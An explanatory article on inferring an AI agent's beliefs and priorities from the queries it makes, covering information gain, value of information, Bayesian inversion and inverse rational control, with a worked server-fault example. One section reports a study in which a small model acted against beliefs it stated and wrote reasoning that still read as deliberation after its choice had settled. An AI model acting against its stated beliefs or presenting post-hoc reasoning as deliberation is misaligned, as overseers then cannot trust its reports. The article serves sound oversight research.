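# Inferring an AI agent's beliefs and priorities from the information it chooses to seek

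## What a query can reveal, and how a rational agent chooses one

An agent that has to act without knowing everything relevant will usually look for information first. A doctor orders a blood test, a scientist runs an experiment, and a software agent built on a language model opens a file or searches the web. Each of these is a query, an act whose purpose is to obtain information. No agent can query everything, so its choice of queries depends on what it thinks possible and on what it cares about. An observer may therefore be able to infer both from the agent's queries. Researchers have studied this problem under names including inverse planning, inverse active sensing and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. All of these approaches need an account of which query a sensible agent would choose.

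Here, an agent's "beliefs" and "priorities" mean whatever best explains and predicts its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) traces this usage to the interpretationist school in philosophy, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This definition makes no claim about consciousness.

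An invented case shows what there is to infer. A server has failed, and a software agent must choose a repair. There are four possible causes:

- A: the disk is full.
- B: the latest software update is faulty.
- C: the database is overloaded.
- D: an intruder has tampered with the machine.

The agent reads the login records and finds no trace of an intruder. It reads the disk-usage report and finds plenty of free space. Then it stops looking and rolls back the latest update. It never opens the list of changes in that update or looks at the database's load figures. The agent's query log is the ordered record of its queries, the answers it received and the point where it stopped.

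An observer, the person or program that sees the log, can already draw several inferences from it. The agent spent time on the login records, so it must have taken intrusion seriously. It checked them first, which suggests that it either thought an intrusion likely or feared missing one. It may have skipped the database because it thought C improbable, because C never occurred to it, or because the load figures take too long to collect. It rolled back an update it had not examined, so any remaining doubt did not seem worth another query. To judge how strongly the log supports each of these inferences, the observer needs a forward model, a rule that predicts which query an agent will choose given its beliefs and priorities.

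### Uncertainty and expected information gain

The four causes are the agent's hypotheses, the possible states of the world it is trying to decide between. Its prior is the probability it gives each one before the first query. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B, and 1/8 each for C and D.

Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise these numbers when an answer arrives. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a perfectly reliable report shows that the disk is not full, A drops to zero and the other three rescale to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Unreliable answers move the numbers less. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on the game Battleship, assumes that each yes/no answer is wrong with a fixed probability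 ε. The probabilities of hypotheses that agree with the answer are therefore multiplied by 1 − ε and the others by ε, before rescaling. With an error rate of one in ten, the same disk report would lower A from 50% to 10% rather than to zero.

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Claude Shannon's formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

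and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and greatest when all are equally likely, which for four causes makes 2 bits. The prior above has an entropy of 1.75 bits. In this case the number has a direct meaning: an agent that asked "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?", stopping as soon as it knew the cause, would need 1.75 questions on average.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that one could judge an experiment by how much it should reduce this uncertainty. The quantity now goes by the name of expected information gain. For a query q with possible answers a,

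EIG(q) = H(hypotheses) − Σ P(a) × H(hypotheses after answer a)

so it is the entropy now, minus the average entropy once the answer is in. The disk report has an even chance of settling the matter completely, leaving 0 bits, and an even chance of leaving B, C and D at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is 1.5 bits. The average is 0.75 bits, and the expected gain is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit.

There is a shortcut. As *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) sets out, expected information gain is the same thing as the mutual information between answer and hypothesis, and mutual information is symmetric. One can therefore compute it from the other side, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if one knew the true hypothesis. For a reliable yes/no question the second term vanishes, because the true hypothesis fixes the answer. What is left is the binary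 entropy of p, the probability of a "yes":

EIG(q) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This curve is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at one bit when p = 1/2. By this measure, the best question is the one whose answer the agent finds hardest to guess. This is the familiar strategy for Twenty Questions. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) describes the questioner as trying at each turn to split the set of remaining items. Twenty questions that each halve the set exactly can identify one item among about a million.

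Grand and colleagues give the corresponding formula for unreliable answers. The expected information gain is the binary entropy of the noisy answer minus the binary entropy of the error rate ε, which is the uncertainty due to noise alone. The gain is still highest when yes and no are equally likely, but noise lowers it. At an error rate of one in ten, such a question yields about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

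In these formulas, p is the agent's own probability, so a query that looks pointless to someone who already knows the answer may be the best one available to an agent that does not. If the agent chooses its queries this way, each choice gives an observer some evidence about the probabilities the agent assigns.

### The value of information and the cost of a query

Lindley meant his measure for cases where the object of an experiment is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". José Bernardo later gave it a footing in decision theory, in 1979, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. But the agent with the broken server does have a decision to make, and for that purpose bits are the wrong currency. The standard alternative is the value of information, which Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, credit to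 Howard's work of 1966. It is the average improvement in the final decision, by the agent's own priorities, that an answer can bring:

V(q) = (expected loss of the best action now) − Σ P(a) × (expected loss of the best action after answer a)

A query has no value, however informative, if no possible answer would change what the agent does. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022) give an example. A searcher has to classify a specimen as species A (70% likely) or species B (30%), and may look at either its claw or its eye before deciding. The claw has the higher information gain, at 0.19 bits on average against 0.10 for the eye. But one form of the claw makes species A 51% likely and the other makes it 95% likely, so the searcher says "species A" either way and is right 70% of the time, as before. The eye usually changes the probabilities only slightly, but about one time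 in nine it takes a form that makes species B 81% likely. The searcher then changes the answer, which raises overall accuracy from 70% to 77%.

In that example all errors count the same, which is seldom true of real priorities. The server case shows what happens when they count differently. We assume that a wrong repair adds an hour of outage, a missed intruder counts as ten hours, and a needless rebuild of the whole machine, the proper response to an intruder, counts as four. The table compares the agent's four possible first queries under these priorities and under simpler ones in which every mistake counts as one hour. It also lists the delay each query causes, in minutes.

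| First query | Chance of "yes" | Expected information gain | Value if every mistake costs an hour | Value if a missed intruder costs ten hours | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-usage report (A) | 1/2 | 1.00 bit | 15 min | 15 min | 1 min |
| List of changes in the update (B) | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 15 min | 15 min | 30 min |
| Database load figures (C) | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 7.5 min | 7.5 min | 30 min |
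| Login records (D) | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 7.5 min | 75 min | 10 min |

The 75 minutes is the difference between the agent's expected loss without a query and its expected loss after reading the login records. Without a query, the agent's best action is to clear the disk, which carries a 3/8 chance of losing an hour and a 1/8 chance of losing ten, an expected loss of 97.5 minutes. If it reads the login records first, it will catch any intruder, leaving only the 3/8 chance of losing an hour, an expected loss of 22.5 minutes. Learning the true cause outright would save the full 97.5 minutes. This is the value of perfect information, and no query can be worth more.

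Each step in the opening log follows from subtracting the time a query takes from the time it should save on average. Checking the login records saves a net 65 minutes, far more than any other query, so the agent starts there. When they come up clean, reading the disk report would save about 17 minutes and takes one. When that comes up clean too, the probability of B is 2/3 and that of C is 1/3. Reading the list of changes would settle which is true, but it would save only 20 minutes on average and takes 30, so the agent stops investigating and rolls back the update.

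An agent with the same prior but the simpler priorities would read the same two records in the opposite order. It would start with the disk report, because at the outset the login records are not worth the ten minutes they take. Once the report rules out the disk, an intrusion is twice as probable as before, and the login records are worth the time. Only the order of the two queries distinguishes this agent from the one that fears an intruder.

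A rational agent considers costs and benefits when it chooses which question to ask. *Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012) rejects as "distinctly wrong" the intuition that they should matter only after the agent has found out the truth as accurately as it can. In the paper's simulations, many highly informative tests are useless under the rewards that apply.

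The calculations above look only one query ahead, which matters for anyone using these formulas as a forward model. Meder and colleagues describe a task with four categories in which starting with the most informative query, worth 0.83 bits, leads to a longer search than starting with one worth 0.65 bits. After the 0.65-bit query, a single further query, worth a full bit, always completes the search. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so theorists often assume one-step choice as much for convenience as for realism.

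Impatience also complicates the inference. Grand and colleagues let their player ask a question only if the chance of a hit after hearing the answer, multiplied by a discount factor between zero and one, exceeds the chance of a hit right now. A player with a low discount factor shoots early, and an observer who ignores the factor might mistake that impatience for confidence.

Shannon's entropy is also not the only way to measure uncertainty. Hartley's older measure counts only how many hypotheses remain possible, so under it a query has value only if some answer could rule a hypothesis out. By that standard, neither the claw nor the eye is worth checking. Information gain and the value of a free query can never be negative on average, yet Meder and colleagues point out that people sometimes prefer not to know something, such as whether they carry a gene for a disease. An observer whose forward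 model omits this preference would have to attribute an unopened file to indifference or to the cost of opening it.

### From scores to choices, and back again

So far the agent always picks the query with the highest score. Real agents do not, and a forward model that allowed no lapses would collapse at the first one: a single odd query would have probability zero under every belief the observer had in mind. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann policy:

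P(q) = exp(β × U(q)) / Σ exp(β × U(q′))

Here U(q) is the score of a query, either its expected information gain or its value minus its cost, and the sum runs over all the options, including stopping. The number β is the agent's choice consistency. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, it comes to pick the top-scoring option almost always.

Suppose U is net value in hours, stopping scores zero, and β is 5 per hour. The agent that counts a missed intruder as ten hours then opens the login records first about 98% of the time, while the agent with the same prior that counts every mistake as one hour does so about 15% of the time. The size of β means little without its units, since 5 per hour differs from 5 per bit. Some papers report its inverse, the temperature. For example, the simulated forager in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) has a temperature of 0.2.

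With a forward model in hand, the step back to beliefs and priorities is one more use of Bayes' rule, this time by the observer:

P(beliefs, priorities | query log) ∝ P(query log | beliefs, priorities) × P(beliefs, priorities)

This is inversion. The first factor on the right is the product of the softmax probabilities of the choices in the log, with the agent's beliefs updated after every answer. The second is the observer's view, before seeing the log, of which beliefs and priorities are plausible. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the same pair of formulas to infer animated characters' goals from their movements. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) applies the method to information-gathering, recovering an agent's preferences and strategy from its observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also recovers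 the agent's costs of acquiring information. It notes that the inverse problem is ill-posed, so many different answers can fit the same data.

How much an observer can learn from a choice depends on the options the agent passed over. *Inference about inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic models of the mind, illustrates this with a vending machine. Button a gives a bagel nine times in ten, and button b is equally likely to give a bagel or a cookie. If Sally presses b, she probably wants a cookie, because someone who wanted a bagel would more likely have pressed a. In the chapter's model, about 83% of cookie-seekers and 36% of bagel-seekers press b, so an observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely would become about 70% sure that she wants a cookie. If both buttons gave cookies nine times in ten, the observer could learn nothing about her tastes from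 her choice.

Effort is similarly informative. If Sally wants a cookie, knows how the machine works and presses a button twice, a single press probably would not have worked. To apply both lessons to query logs, the observer has to know which other queries the agent could have made and how much effort each would have taken. An agent reveals more by choosing a query that takes more effort when an easier one is available than by choosing the easier one.

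### Other ways to learn what an agent believes

Some ways to learn what a language model thinks may seem more direct than inferring it from the information the model seeks. One could ask the model, read the reasoning it writes before acting, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

Asking a model what it believes can work well. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney-disease screening, the social-deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests were for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers tested whether a single hidden number per case, estimated from some of the responses, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and these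 models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of it. Weaker models were much less predictable.

An agent's actions can still conflict with its stated beliefs. Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as it made 3,194 moves in a text maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way anyway. These cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

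The model's written reasoning had a different weakness. It usually still read as deliberation after the model's choice had settled. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at intermediate points and forced a choice, to see which move the model favoured at that moment. In the 753 decisions where they could identify when the text openly committed to a move, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (word fragments). The reasoning did affect the choice, though. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text.

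Activations were also an unreliable guide to the agent's beliefs. A probe is a simple program trained to read a fact, such as the agent's position, from the activations. Before the model reasoned, probes identified its exact cell in unfamiliar situations 35% of the time and came within one step of it 96% of the time. After reasoning, these figures fell to 13% and 61%, even though the model's moves had become more consistent with the beliefs that the probes decoded. Editing the activations gave only limited control over the move. So a probe may find information that the agent does not use, or miss information that it does. All of these results come from one model in one small, fully visible maze, and they concern its moves, not its queries.

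A query log has some practical advantages over these sources. Queries are actions, they usually use some of the agent's resources, and an observer can record them without questioning the agent or inspecting its internals. But a log can also mislead, because every inference from it depends on the forward model. If the agent in the opening example read the login records first only because they were at the top of a list, an observer who assumed it had carefully weighed the resources each query required would wrongly conclude that it feared intruders.

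## Working back from queries to hypotheses and priors

An observer can infer an agent's priors by listing candidates and keeping a running score for each. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes this method for an observer watching a player hunt for keys and gems in a maze. The observer lists the possible combinations of goals and beliefs and gives each a starting weight. After every move, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability that a player with those goals and beliefs would have made that move. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of each combination.

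Queries can take the place of moves, but the observer then has to update each hypothetical agent's beliefs after every answer, before scoring its next choice. This is because an agent that asks questions learns from the answers, whereas the player in the maze already knows where everything is.

### A worked example

The failed server had four possible causes: a full disk (A), a faulty update (B), an overloaded database (C) and an intruder (D). To keep priorities out of the calculation, suppose that queries carry no penalty, answers are reliable and the agent wants only information. The agent scores each query by expected information gain, looking one step ahead, and chooses by the softmax rule with a consistency of 10 per bit. The observer considers two candidate priors over A, B, C and D: a skewed one of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a uniform one of 1/4 each.

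The agent can begin with "Is it A?" or "Is it A or B?", and it asks "Is it A?". The answer is no. If the agent began with the skewed prior, it now assigns B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it began with the uniform prior, it assigns them 1/3 each. It can now ask about B, C or D, and it asks "Is it B?". The table lists the score of each option in bits and the chance that each hypothetical agent would choose it.

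| Option | Gain, skewed prior | Chance, skewed prior | Gain, uniform prior | Chance, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: "Is it A?" | 1.00 | 87% | 0.81 | 13% |
| First choice: "Is it A or B?" | 0.81 | 13% | 1.00 | 87% |
| Second choice: "Is it B?" | 1.00 | 77% | 0.92 | 33% |
| Second choice: "Is it C?" | 0.81 | 12% | 0.92 | 33% |
| Second choice: "Is it D?" | 0.81 | 12% | 0.92 | 33% |

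The first choice favours the skewed prior by 87 to 13, or 6.6 to 1. The second favours it by 77 to 33, or 2.3 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of about 15 to 1, so an observer who initially considered the two priors equally likely would become 94% sure of the skewed one. An observer who had reason to think uniform priors were ten times as common as skewed ones would reach odds of only 1.5 to 1.

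With more than two candidates, equal starting weights can favour some claims over others. If the observer spreads the weights evenly over every possible prior on four causes, the claim "the agent thinks A more likely than not" starts with a probability of only 1/8. Ying and colleagues met the same problem in their maze. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "there is a red key in box 1", so equal weights on arrangements give the first claim a higher starting probability. They instead start each claim at 50%, so that the result reflects only how strongly the player's actions favour the claim over its negation.

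If the agent had no inside knowledge of the server, the answer "no" does not shift the odds directly, because the state of the disk determines that answer whatever the agent believed beforehand. The answer still matters because it changes the agent's beliefs before its next choice.

If the agent did have inside knowledge, the observer can learn about the world as well as about the agent. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, give the example of a government that buys anthrax and may have secretly tested a vaccine against it. The purchase is then evidence about whether the vaccine works. Their method assumes that all agents start from the same prior and differ only in what they have observed since. Under that assumption, the skewed "prior" in the server example would come from earlier observations that the log leaves out. The inversion recovers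 the agent's beliefs at the start of the log, whatever their origin.

Milch and Koller also allow for an observer who is unsure what the agent has seen. They add a variable for whether the agent observed a given fact, and the observer reasons about that variable along with the other unknowns. This would help with query logs, because an agent may open a long file and read only the first page. If the observer assumed the agent had read the whole file, the resulting error about the agent's beliefs would carry into every later step of the calculation.

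### The effect of choice consistency

The odds of 15 to 1 depend on how reliably the agent picks the best query. At a consistency of 2 per bit, an agent with the skewed prior asks "Is it A?" 59% of the time, and an agent with the uniform prior asks it 41% of the time. For the second choice, the probabilities are 42% and 33%. The odds in favour of the skewed prior, given the same log, are then only 1.8 to 1. An observer who thought the two levels of consistency equally likely could average over them, which gives about 5 to 1.

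An agent with low consistency may still be choosing carefully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields arrived at the softmax rule, but economists attribute the apparent randomness to factors that the observer can't see. Given those factors, the decision-maker may be choosing the best option every time. For example, a software agent may check the login records because a user mentioned a strange login in an earlier message, and the check will look random to an observer who hasn't seen that message.

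### What two choices leave open

The skewed prior beats the uniform one in the comparison above, but it may not be the right one. With these menus, "Is it A?" is the better first question whenever the agent thinks A is more likely than C and D combined (and gives B some probability). "Is it B?" is then the best second question whenever neither C nor D is more likely than B. Many priors meet both conditions. One of them, with 40% each on A and B and 10% each on C and D, makes the log 1.2 times as probable as the skewed prior does.

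So each choice gives the observer something like an inequality between probabilities, though an uncertain one because the agent is inconsistent. To narrow the range, the observer needs choices for which the remaining candidate priors make different predictions. If the agent first had to choose between "Is it A?" and "Is it B?", the skewed prior would predict "Is it A?" 87% of the time, while the 40–40–10–10 prior would predict an even split. Repeating the original choice many times would be less useful, because both priors make the same question the more likely choice.

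### Which hypotheses the agent has in mind

The agent may not have thought of all four causes. Suppose a third candidate has never considered an intruder and gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It chooses its first question just as the agent with the skewed prior does, because both give A a probability of 1/2 and "A or B" a probability of 3/4. After the "no", it considers B and C equally likely. Asking about either would settle the matter, so it asks "Is it B?" half the time, while the agent that has thought of intruders asks it 77% of the time. The agent with all four causes in mind is therefore about 1.5 times as likely to produce the whole log, which is very weak evidence in its favour.

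If the second question had been "Is it D?", the odds would have been about 5,000 to 1. An agent that assigns D zero probability has nothing to gain from asking about it and would do so only by a very rare mistake. Asking about a cause is therefore strong evidence that the agent thinks it possible, but not asking may be only weak evidence that the agent has ruled it out.

A query reveals a distinction that the agent draws. "Is it A?" separates a full disk from every other cause, and "Is it B?" separates a faulty update from the causes that remain. Neither question separates C from D, so the agent might have two distinct causes in mind or just a vague "something else".

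The observer's list of hypotheses can also be too short. Suppose the agent suspects a failing power supply and checks the voltage readings. If the readings have no bearing on A, B, C or D, the query has zero expected gain under every prior over these hypotheses. One such query could be a lapse, but a series about the same component suggests that the agent is considering a cause the observer left out.

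### Why the menu matters

As in the vending-machine example, all these odds depend on the options the agent passed over. If the alternative to "Is it A?" had been "Is it C?", the choice would have favoured the skewed prior by only 2 to 1, because an agent with the uniform prior would have been indifferent. The options that count are the queries the agent knew it could make. If it did not know that the database keeps load figures, we cannot infer how likely it thought an overload was from the fact that it didn't check them.

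The result also depends on how the observer counts the options. "Is it C or D?" provides the same information as "Is it A or B?", with yes and no swapped. If the observer adds it to the first menu as a separate option, the odds in favour of the skewed prior rise from 6.6 to 1 to about 11 to 1, although nothing about the agent has changed. This happens because the softmax rule gives every listed option a share of the probability, so adding a rewording of a good question lowers the probability of the others.

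An observer may know every tool that a software agent has but cannot list every query it could write in free text, because a search engine accepts any string of words and most useful searches have many near-equivalents. One remedy is to group the queries that divide the hypotheses in the same way and count each group once. For example, a yes/no question can divide four causes in seven ways. If the agent could choose any of the seven, asking "Is it A?" first favours the skewed prior by about 9 to 1.

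### Inverse rational control

The server's fault stays the same while the agent investigates, but many agents must track a world that changes. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater and Xaq Pitkow extend the inversion to such cases. They assume that the agent behaves rationally given its own, possibly mistaken, view of how the world works.

Their forward model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a hidden state that changes by chance and in response to the agent's actions. The agent sees only unreliable signals of that state, which it uses to update its probabilities for the possible states. It chooses actions for their long-run reward, counting later rewards for less. The probabilities summarise everything relevant that the agent has seen, so they are enough to determine its best action. This model covers long-run rewards, whereas the one in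 the server example covered only the next query.

The test was a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and vanishes at random in each box, and a coloured light on each box roughly indicates whether it holds food. The agent can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Food is worth 1 unit of reward, each press deducts 0.3, and each switch between boxes deducts 0.4. Opening a box is partly a query, since it shows whether there is food inside, and partly an attempt to collect the food.

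The researchers gave a simulated agent false assumptions about this world. When the first box was empty, food appeared in it with probability 0.15 per time step, and once there, it vanished with probability 0.05 per time step. The agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. It was also wrong about the second box and about how reliable the colours were. The observer knew the structure of the task and saw the colours, the agent's actions and its rewards over 5,000 time steps, but did not know the agent's assumptions or its costs.

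To recover the agent's assumptions and costs, the observer starts with a guess at them and works out what the agent probably believed at each step. The observer then adjusts the guess to make the agent's behaviour more probable, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving. The procedure can settle on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In this test, the estimated assumptions and costs came close to the true values, and the estimated beliefs about the food correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs from moment to moment.

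The remaining errors offset each other. The estimates made the agent too optimistic about how often food appeared and how long it lasted, but they also set the cost of pressing the button too high. When the researchers simulated a second agent with the estimated values, it behaved much like the first despite its somewhat different beliefs and costs. It chose each action about as often, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses.

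The researchers suggest that the method could also detect mistakes about structure, such as a superstition that the food in one box depends on the food in the other, but only if the observer included that superstition among the candidates. The published test was easier than a real case would be, because it used a simulated agent that followed the same kind of model the observer was fitting.

### Moving agents, animals and people

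A later version, *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), handles continuous movement. It trains a family of optimal agents that covers the possible assumptions about the task, then finds the agent that best explains the observed behaviour. Its test also used a simulated agent.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) includes a simulation that comes closer to a query. An agent has to reach a target in a dark room with a light on one side, and it can judge its own position better the nearer it is to the light. The best route starts by moving away from the target and towards the light. An observer could explain this detour by saying that the agent may need to find out where it is, or that it may like the light.

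The researchers simulated 100 such journeys by an agent that had no preference for the light. Their method, which tracks what the agent could have believed at each point, correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. A standard method that didn't model the agent's uncertainty attributed it to a preference for that side of the room. So an observer who leaves beliefs out of the forward model may mistake a query for a preference.

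Straub and colleagues represent the agent's belief as a best estimate with bell-shaped uncertainty around it. They expect their method to be inaccurate when the agent's belief is split between distinct possibilities. That limits its use for query logs, where an agent is often choosing between rival explanations such as a faulty update and an overloaded database. They also doubt that the method would work with many unknown quantities.

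*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) describes the first application of inverse rational control to experimental data. Monkeys used a joystick to steer towards a target that appeared briefly and then vanished, and had to judge their position from the apparent flow of the scene around them. According to the best-fitting model, the monkeys changed how much weight they gave to what they saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and they valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side. The model reproduced the monkeys' behaviour, but researchers can't check its estimates against the monkeys' true assumptions, as they can with a simulated agent.

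Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied a related method to people following a blob with a computer mouse. The blob moved at random, with no tendency to keep going in the same direction. The model that best explained the data allowed people to be wrong about this. Under that model, two of the three participants expected the blob to have some momentum, and the third expected almost none.

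These researchers first tested the method on simulated data. With two minutes of tracking, their 95% ranges for the agent's perceptual uncertainty ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. In a second set of human data, the model with mistaken beliefs best explained two of the three participants, and a model with correct beliefs did better for the third. The inferred expectation of momentum summarizes well how two people moved the mouse, but the study did not separately measure what they expected.

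Neither the monkeys' steering nor the mouse-tracking consisted mainly of queries, but these studies show that the inversion can work on living subjects in short, tightly controlled tasks. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, researchers had not yet applied such methods to extended natural tasks. They considered it an open question whether the methods would scale to such data.

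Inference is also harder when the agent learns. The forager in the two-box task updates its beliefs about the food but never revises its assumptions about how often food appears. For an animal that learns, the observer also needs a model of why it learns the way it does, according to an interview on inverse rational control from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute. Brains are unlikely to learn optimally, because the connections between neurons typically receive only local information.

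### Inferring the search rule

The studies so far assumed a rule for choosing actions and inferred beliefs, sometimes along with costs. Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*, instead designed a game in which they could be fairly confident of what people believed, and used it to infer how people decided where to look next.

Each of their 28 participants played at least 228 rounds of a search for an invisible "hotspot" on a computer screen. Clicks closer to the hotspot scored higher, and each click had to be near the previous one. The first click was a blind guess. From the change in score, the player could then tell whether that direction was good, but not whether the hotspot lay to the left or the right of it. If the score had improved, the player could use this information by going straight on or gather more by turning, and a 90-degree turn was purely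 a query.

The researchers inferred each person's rule from the second move alone. By the third move, a player could in principle work out the direction of the hotspot, so different rules would lead to nearly the same move. As in the server example, a choice is informative only if the candidates predict different choices.

The candidate rules came from Bayesian optimisation, a set of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function in few trials. The first rule picks the spot most likely to beat the best score so far by a given margin, and the second picks the spot with the largest expected improvement. The third picks the spot with the highest optimistic estimate, such as the score that the player thinks the spot has a 5% chance of exceeding. To apply any of these rules, the researchers needed an account of what the player believed about the unexplored area. They assumed that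 players treated the score as a flat slope near their current position. This was approximately true, and the simple design made it easy for players to grasp. Without that assumption, the researchers could not have separated players' beliefs from their search rules.

Many players explored more than the standard rules could explain. The researchers therefore added a minimum turning angle, which could differ depending on whether the score had improved or worsened. The extended rules predicted held-out rounds better for most players. By this account, six players explored heavily whether or not their first click had raised the score, and nine always stayed close to the direction indicated by the score. A few explored more after an improvement, and others after a setback.

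Sandholtz and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true rule. When that rule was among the candidates, the method's 95% ranges usually contained it about as often as they should. The researchers then removed the true type of rule from the candidates. In one case, the simulated players sought the best chance of beating their top score by 15 points. After 10 rounds, both remaining types of rule usually seemed plausible. After 100 rounds, the method ruled out one and kept the other in every simulation, although neither had produced the data.

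With more data, the method became more confident in a wrong answer, because it could only compare the candidates on its list. The researchers found the same problem in their human data by plotting each player's moves against the best-fitting rule. No standard rule closely matched one player's moves, and this was one of the mismatches that led them to add the minimum turn. An observer of query logs can similarly check whether the best candidate prior predicts the agent's later queries well, or only better than the other candidates do.

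## Working back from queries to priorities

An observer who already knows what an agent believes can infer its priorities from which queries it chose and when it stopped querying. These priorities are how strongly the agent prefers to avoid each kind of mistake, each delay and each query.

### What stopping reveals

Suppose that only two causes of a fault remain, and that the less likely one has probability p. A single reliable query, at a cost of c, would settle the matter. If the agent stops now, it will act on the likelier cause and be wrong with probability p. If a mistake costs it L, the query saves p × L on average, so it is worth making only if

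p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If the query takes ten minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, the agent should stop whenever its remaining doubt is below 1/6. If a mistake wastes ten hours, the threshold falls to 1/60. Unreliable queries, which reduce doubt a little at a time, change these thresholds, but an agent still searches longer when its mistakes waste more time.

The log from the failed server gives several bounds of this kind. Suppose the observer knows the agent's prior and how long each query takes, but not how bad the agent considers a wrong repair or a missed intruder. Suppose also that the agent looks one query ahead and always picks the best option. It skipped the 30-minute list of changes when its remaining doubt was 1/3, which makes sense only if it considers a wrong repair less bad than losing an hour and a half. Earlier, it spent a minute on the disk report, which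 would have been a waste if it considered a wrong repair less bad than losing three and a half minutes.

The order of the queries gives another bound. If a wrong repair wastes an hour, opening the login records before the disk report makes sense only if missing an intruder wastes more than 3 hours and 12 minutes. The example set these losses at one hour and ten hours, so the bounds are correct but wide.

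Further cases can narrow the estimate of how bad the agent considers a mistake, provided that its doubt varies from case to case. If an agent skips a ten-minute query when its doubt is 10% but makes one when its doubt is 15%, it must consider a mistake as bad as losing between 67 and 100 minutes. Seeing it skip the query at 10% a hundred times would give only the upper limit.

### Inverse active sensing

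Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *Inverse Active Sensing*. Their agent runs tests one at a time and has to commit to a decision before a deadline, without knowing when the deadline will fall. For a doctor making a diagnosis, the deadline might be a complication of the disease. The risk of reaching the deadline at each step depends on the true state of the world and on the test, since an invasive test may itself bring on a complication.

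The agent's loss in each case has three parts:

loss = a(θ), if the agent decides wrongly
  + b(θ), if the deadline comes before the decision
  + the sum of w(q) × c(q) over all the queries it made

Here θ is the true hypothesis, c(q) is the fixed price of query q, and the weights a, b and w are the agent's priorities. The weights a and b can differ between hypotheses, so missing a lethal disease can count for more than missing a mild one. An agent can also treat one of two equally priced tests as more of a burden, because w can differ between queries.

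The deadline affects the agent's beliefs as well as its losses. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and that during a test 30% of patients with the first disease develop a complication, compared with 10% of those with the second. If no complication appears, the probability of the first disease falls to 44% before the agent sees the test result. An observer who ignored this effect would get the agent's later beliefs wrong.

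The deadline also changes which query is best. The best agent balances the information a test offers against the risk, weighted by b, that the test will bring on the deadline. So an agent that skips the most informative test may be avoiding that risk.

Unequal weights complicate the rule that higher stakes lead to longer searches. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent choosing among three hypotheses settles most readily on the one that would be worst to miss and demands more certainty before settling on the others. A doctor who fears missing a tumour may therefore refer a patient quickly on weak evidence, but order many tests before declaring the patient healthy. In another illustration, the researchers lowered the weight on the cost of every test, and the agent began to double-check each result before acting on it.

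To work backwards, the observer needs a rule that connects the weights to the agent's choices. The method allows for several. An optimal agent plans its whole search in advance, taking account of what it might learn at each step. A greedy agent chooses each query as if it would have to decide straight afterwards. An information-maximising agent goes by expected information gain. The inversion then works as before, with softmax choices, except that the observer also has to infer which rule the agent follows:

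P(rule, weights, consistency | logs) ∝ P(rule) × P(weights | rule) × P(consistency) × the product of the probabilities of all the agent's choices

The product includes every query and final decision in every case. The researchers preferred the full distribution over weights to a single best estimate, because several sets of weights almost always fit the data.

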